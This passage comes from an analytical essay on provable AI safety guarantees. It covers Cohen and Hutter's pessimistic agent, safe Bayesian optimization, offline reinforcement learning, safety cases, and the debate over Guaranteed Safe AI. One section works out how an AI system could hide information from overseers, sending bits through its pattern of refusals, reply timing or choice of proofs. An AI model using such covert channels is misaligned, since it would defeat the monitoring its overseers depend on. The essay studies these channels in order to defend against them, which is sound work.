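Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety rule. It relies only on the limit $L$ on steepness and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. If a safe setting $x_t$ gave a reading of $y_t$, the true performance at any other setting $x$ is at least

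$$y_t-E-L\,d(x_t,x),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the settings. LoSBO tries $x$ only if this number is at least $h$. With a reading of 0.85 and an error of at most 0.05, the safe distance in the earlier example is again 0.15. The guarantee has no failure probability, and the engineer can adjust $\beta_t$ freely because it now affects only the search for good settings. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that it will explore well, although it did so in the researchers' experiments.

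They argue that engineers can often obtain $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. This is more realistic than guessing a norm, but the value of $L$ is still a claim about untested settings. A cliff makes $L$ large too. Tokmak and colleagues consider $L$ about as hard to estimate as the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026), a review, also calls finding such a limit "not trivial".

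Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses one of the largest norms among them as $B$. A neural network can raise this value but can't lower it. As data accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound gets tighter. In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. In a simulated moon landing, by contrast, SafeOpt with a norm set too low repeatedly crashed the lander.

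Their theorem assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the distribution that produced the norms of the 1,000 artificial functions. They admit that this "implies a sampling oracle", since nobody can sample functions from nature's distribution, and that it amounts to a prior. If abrupt changes are more common in real machines than in the random functions, the estimated norm will be too low too often. The guarantee is also modest at the settings they used. The probability of safety is at least $0.9\times0.99$, or 89.1%, and that bound holds with 99% confidence.

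Later work still needs a premise of this kind. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the norm as known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a safe starting policy and a known bound on the error of a prior model, which might come from a simulator or old data. It points out that without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics, no one can certify any policy as safe. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues the effort to estimate the norm from samples and checks the resulting error bound on a function reconstructed from 50 points.

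### Pessimism about a fixed set of data

A related form of pessimism helps when an agent can't experiment. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier decisions, such as a hospital's files. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one that was tried only a few times and happened to turn out well. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate.

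In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice. Let $r(a)$ be the true average reward of action $a$, $\hat r(a)$ the estimate from the data and $\Gamma(a)$ a limit on the error of that estimate. The agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat r(a)-\Gamma(a)$. If $a^*$ is the action that is really best, then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

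The agent therefore does worse than the best action by at most twice its uncertainty about that action, however uncertain it is about the others. If one drug averages 0.60 over 10,000 patients and another averages 0.70 over 25, subtracting an error limit of $1/\sqrt n$ gives scores of 0.59 and 0.50, so the agent picks the better-tested drug. For decisions with many steps, similar bounds add up the uncertainty along the path that the best policy would take.

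This is a limit on lost reward, and a catastrophe may reduce average reward very little. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, a policy that kills one more patient in a hundred loses only 0.01. With an error limit of 0.01 for the best drug, the theorem allows a loss of 0.02. Cohen and Hutter's theorem, by contrast, can cover the first action that carries a 1% risk of death, as long as a fast enough program can detect it.

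The inequality also requires $\Gamma$ to be a true upper bound on the error. Practical systems often train several neural networks on the same record and use their disagreement as the penalty, or take the lowest of their estimates. Disagreement can be a useful warning, but the networks can also agree and all be wrong. If the record contains only doses up to 10 milligrams, and higher doses have always worked better, five networks may all extend that trend to 20 milligrams, where the drug is toxic and the penalty should be large but is small. Fiedler and colleagues used Gaussian processes with the correct kernel, and a constant multiple of the standard deviation still failed to bound the error in more than a quarter of the fits.

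### Language-model agents

Cohen and Hutter's β has almost nothing to act on in an agent built on a large language model, as developers train it in 2026. The agent's network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, but it has no list of world-models with posterior probabilities that a designer could sort and cut off at 99%. The agent may write that it is 95% sure a command is harmless, but no fixed rule connects that number to whether it runs the command. The KL penalty that developers have used in training is a numerical caution parameter, but it isn't based on a worst case.

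Such agents sometimes ask their users for help. They may do so because training made a question likely in that situation, or because the software around the model requires permission for certain commands. Neither mechanism is the theorem's rule for deferring. A permission rule can be reliable for the commands it lists, but it can't be relied on to catch dangers nobody anticipated.

The theorem also concerns one agent with one history. A developer may run many copies of a model at once, each with its own history. Even if each copy met the theorem's conditions with a failure probability of 1%, and the failures were independent, 500 copies could have a 99% chance of at least one failure. The designer would have to divide the tolerated risk among the copies and so set a higher β in each.

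### Assurance without a theorem

Developers of advanced AI systems offer assurance through safety policies, which describe what a company will assess and how it will respond but don't derive a failure probability from a model of the agent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the protocols that leading companies use to try to keep the risks of their models acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023 and counts twelve companies with such policies. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its safety practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company still relies on its older Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks.

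A safety case is a more demanding form of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them.

A theorem with a caution parameter could be one part of a safety case. For the pump, the safety case might start by claiming that the agent will probably never flood the village. Cohen and Hutter's proof would support that claim, but the developer would also need evidence for each premise: that the model class contains the zero-reward copy, that β is high enough for the copy's prior, that the software computes the top set correctly, and that the mentor can be trusted with the pump. A developer of a language-model agent would have no evidence for the first three premises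 and would have to argue from tests, monitoring and restricted access instead. Tests can provide evidence about a real system that the theorem can't, but only for the cases tested.

The two kinds of assurance can also cover different periods. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee begins with the agent's first action, because their agent learns and acts at the same time. A safety case for an agent that can affect the outside world during training would also have to cover the agent from its first action.

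## How to read the claims fairly

A developer who cites the pessimism theorem in a safety case has to state it correctly. In the abstract, Cohen and Hutter state their safety result "given an assumption about the agent's model class". The result also requires enough pessimism, and even then it leaves a probability δ that the agent causes one of the "unprecedented events" it is meant to avoid. The plural "events" is loose, because it could suggest that one value of the pessimism parameter β covers them all. The introduction gives the correct order, in which the event is fixed before β is chosen, but the conclusion is loose again when it describes an agent that avoids "any unprecedented event in an arbitrary complexity class".

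The abstract ends with the phrase "we present a formal solution". The solution shows how to make an agent cautious if computing power is unlimited, a problem Cohen and Hutter rightly call non-trivial. They do not offer a method for building such an agent, and they say in the introduction that they gave up tractability to get the result.

The paper is most careful in its appendix, which contains the argument about the agent and the keyboard. It labels this argument informal and adds that if the argument fails, the work becomes less interesting but not invalid. It also holds the argument's two halves to different standards, on the grounds that, in the spirit of pessimism, a worrying informal argument should be taken more seriously than a reassuring one, which needs more rigour.

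### From a slogan to a true sentence

"A pessimistic agent is provably safe" is false as it stands. The pump example shows what is missing:

1. "Safe" has to refer to a particular event, so the claim becomes "a pessimistic agent never runs the pump fast". This is still false, because the agent with β = 0.7 does so on its first step.
2. Add "if β is high enough for this event". An unlucky run of rewards can still push the zero-reward copy out of the top set.
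3. Add "with probability at least $1-\delta$". The mentor may still run the pump fast, and the agent may then do the same.
4. Replace "never runs the pump fast" with "is never the first to run the pump fast". An agent whose model class lacks the copy can still do this.
5. Add "if the model class contains the copy". A program that only approximates the agent may still lose the copy or misjudge a plan's worst case.
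6. Add "if the agent computes everything exactly and the mentor acts whenever it defers".

The result is longer than the slogan, but it is true:

> Choose an event $E$ and a tolerated failure probability δ. Suppose the agent's model class contains $\mu_E$, the zero-reward copy of the true environment, and $1-\beta$ is at most $\delta\,w(\mu_E)$. Suppose also that the agent computes its top set and its worst-case values exactly, and that the mentor acts whenever the agent defers. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is never the first to cause $E$, however long it runs.

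This version requires only the copy to be in the class, not the true environment. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in the class, which ensures that the copy is too. Until $E$ happens, the copy gives every result the same probability as the true environment does, so the gambler argument directly limits how far the copy's posterior can fall. This shortcut is not in their paper, and it helps only with safety, not performance.

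The probability $1-\delta$ accounts for randomness in the environment and in the choices of the agent and the mentor, but not for the developer's doubts about the premises. If $\delta$ is 1% and the developer is 80% confident that every premise holds, the theorem supports a confidence of only $0.8\times0.99$, or about 79%, that the agent will not cause the event. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million raises this figure to just under 80%, and any substantial further increase requires better evidence for the premises.

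### Two claims that go too far

Cohen and Hutter prove that a safe value of β exists for each event, but they don't give that value, because it depends on a prior weight that the designer can't look up. The theorem does show that making $1-\beta$ ten times smaller also makes the bound on the failure probability ten times smaller, whatever the unknown weight is. This is useful for comparing two settings of β, though the bound may be far above the real risk at both.

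The guarantee extends to a system that resembles the ideal agent only if someone shows that each step of the proof still holds for that system. Suppose a developer asks a language model to name three ways a plan could go wrong, scores the plan by the worst of them, and calls a person if the score is low. Like the ideal agent, this system has a list of possibilities, a worst case and a mentor, but nothing ensures that the list includes the relevant danger.

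Better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning may not help Cohen and Hutter's agent, although they hope such heuristics will be a "rising tide" that lifts it too. Researchers usually judge these heuristics by how well they predict, and a zero-reward copy predicts exactly what its original predicts until the event happens. A heuristic could therefore discard every copy without losing any accuracy. The theorem offers engineers a mechanism to imitate, in which the agent keeps taking seriously the possibility that a new action will end badly until evidence rules it out.

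### Two dismissals that go too far

If the theorem's assumptions are false in the real world, nobody can use it to claim a 1% risk. That doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, because the assumptions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the lever example, an agent can be wrong about everything it observes and still be safe if its model class has enough zero-reward copies.

The theorem also shows that an agent can avoid a disaster nobody has described to it, eventually do as well as its mentor, and ask for help less and less often, all at once. This was not obvious, because the related goal of asymptotic optimality requires an agent to try everything. If a pessimistic agent does cause a disaster, investigators can use the proof to identify possible causes, such as a missing copy, a β that was too low, an error in the computation or a mistake by the mentor.

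The theorem is relevant even though nobody can run the agent, a common reason for dismissing it, because it separates a bad decision rule from a lack of computing power. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power controls the pump. Running it fast forever is worth 0.9 in the two models without a penalty, which have 0.80 of the prior, and 0 in the two copies with one. The average is 0.72, while running the pump slowly forever averages 0.625. The agent therefore runs the pump fast and floods the village on its first step. It computes everything perfectly, but a different decision rule would have helped.

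Perfect play in chess is also beyond any computer, but its definition gave programmers something to approximate, and they could measure their progress by playing games. Designers of a cautious agent can't risk learning through a series of catastrophes, so they depend more on checking each approximation against the steps of the proof.

### The case for guarantees

The same disagreement also appears in the wider debate about whether anyone can guarantee that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the pump, the model would cover the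 river and the village, and the specification might limit the risk of a flood to one in a million per year. These designs therefore require someone to define the harm, while Cohen and Hutter's agent does not. Bengio is a co-author of the paper, and his guardrails follow a similar plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is that tests can't rule out failures that the testers didn't find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is suggestive but weak, since materials and inspections improved as well. A capable agent might also search for errors in its engineers' calculations, which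 a bridge can't do.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's coauthors, had made a more radical proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple components, such as sensors and processors, and prove from physics that each one meets its specification or reveals tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems with their own proofs. Early products could include a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in a certain place.

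### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

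He thinks the gap is much wider for the dangers that matter most. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety.

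A safety proof also has to describe the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that the wires and transistors in a DNA synthesiser match those in its proof. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the system at all. Cohen and Hutter's theorem leaves the same gap between the proof and a real machine, because it describes a mathematical agent in a mathematical environment.

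A commenter on Dickson's post says he attacks a stronger proposal than the one his opponents made. According to the commenter, they suggested DNA synthesisers that can't produce *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. The commenter is partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose such machines, but they also give the example of an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. For that, they ask for a model of how molecular structures cause disease. The narrower proposal requires a list of known dangers, and Cohen and Hutter turned to pessimism because a complete list is hard to write.

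Dickson also says his opponents believe in failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can include probabilities of harm, and the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does allow this. The correction matters, but showing that the probability of harm is at most one in a million still requires a reliable model.

### Whether a rough model is enough

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the position paper, answered the critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. She argues that a model is good enough for safety if it includes everything that could happen, since extra possibilities only make the verification more conservative. A range of initial conditions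 can likewise replace exact measurements.

This is a good reply to the demand for a simulation of every cell. But a model can still allow such a wide range of outcomes that the verifier can't approve anything. Suppose the river floods the village at 2.5 metres, and the model can establish only that the level after a fast run will be between 1 and 3 metres. The model is correct, but no verifier could use it to approve a fast run, even if the real level would be 1.2 metres. Designers of a pessimistic agent face the same problem when they add models to its top set.

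Ammann's example of a useful approximation is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and three extra springs in the simulation represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. But she notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot is therefore much stronger evidence that a rough model can support good performance than that it can support a guarantee.

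Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the position paper. In a comment on Ammann's post, he dismisses the idea that models of this kind can be both correct and informative, and calls the programme "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. He also says that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no reason to monitor the system while it runs. That goes too far, because the proof depends on the model, and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. The real weakness of a monitor is that it may detect the error too late, as in the two-door example.

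Ammann describes a design that reduces this danger. An advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety, and the verifier needs to check only about two steps ahead. The designer must know in advance from which states recovery is possible, so the method suits a drone over an empty field better than an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

Supporters also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that an explicit model at least lets outsiders examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model can enter the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

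$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For ε = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps but less than 1% over 5,000. Someone also has to estimate ε, and an estimate from past data may be too low if the agent searches for plans that exploit the model's errors.

Dickson and Ammann disagree less than their titles suggest. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars, drones and critical software safer. Ammann claims only that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, and names passenger aviation and railways as fields that already use such methods. They mostly disagree about how soon engineers could model people, diseases and societies. Dickson grants that AI will probably help with proofs, so better theorem provers alone would not answer his objection. The case for guarantees is strong for devices with a narrow, well-defined task, but guarantees for a system that talks to people or designs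 molecules remain a research proposal until someone builds an example.

### Questions to ask of a safety theorem

Most of these disputes come down to a few questions, which apply to any theorem that promises safety:

1. What counts as a failure, and who has to cause it?
2. How long does the guarantee last?
3. Can the designer work out the required setting in advance?
4. What has to be true of the world, and how could anyone check it?
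5. Which parts of the system have to work perfectly?
6. What happens when the system refuses to act or asks for help?
7. What useful work can the system still do?

Some critics fear that an AI system could hide a message or a dangerous side effect in an answer that passes every check. In a post, Ammann suggests requiring one proof that the answer is correct and another that it is the only correct answer. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

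The claim covers unwanted influence through the choice of an answer, not harm from the answer itself. If the specification doesn't exclude poisons and the only recipe that meets it is for a poison, the verifier will approve that recipe.

The limit applies to one question. A system that can decline any of 1,000 questions can send 1,000 bits through its pattern of refusals, enough for 125 characters of text.

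The required setting is much easier to find than β. If the verifier would accept any of $k$ answers, the system can send at most $\log_2(k+1)$ bits by choosing one of them or declining to answer. For example, if the task is to find the ten different prime factors of a large number, the system could list them in 3,628,800 orders and so send almost 22 bits. If the designer requires increasing order, the verifier would accept only one answer.

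Ammann also mentions a looser version, which limits the entropy of the choice instead of requiring uniqueness. Entropy is an average, so it has the same weakness as a KL budget. A system that gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and the same harmless answer otherwise, has an entropy of only about 0.00002 bits, which almost any limit would allow.

The claim also assumes that information can get out only through the answer. If the system can choose in which of 1,000 seconds to reply, it can send about 10 more bits. If it also writes the proofs, it can pass further information to anyone who reads them, because a true statement usually has many proofs to choose from. Operators could release answers at fixed times and have a machine check the proofs and then delete them. An inspector can confirm that these measures are in place, but nobody can inspect the true environment to check whether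 it is in a model class.

The proof checker has to be free of errors. This is realistic, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for one. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement of the task matches what people want.

When the system declines to answer, people have to manage without its help. If they rely on it to run a power grid, a single refusal at the wrong moment could cause a blackout, so one bit of influence can still do a lot of damage.

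Usefulness is the claim's weakest point, and one commenter asks what share of economically valuable work would qualify. Unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one answer, a drug or a piece of software usually has many acceptable versions. A designer can make the answer unique by asking for the shortest program that works, with ties broken alphabetically. But the system then has to prove that every shorter program fails, which is usually far harder than proving that one works.
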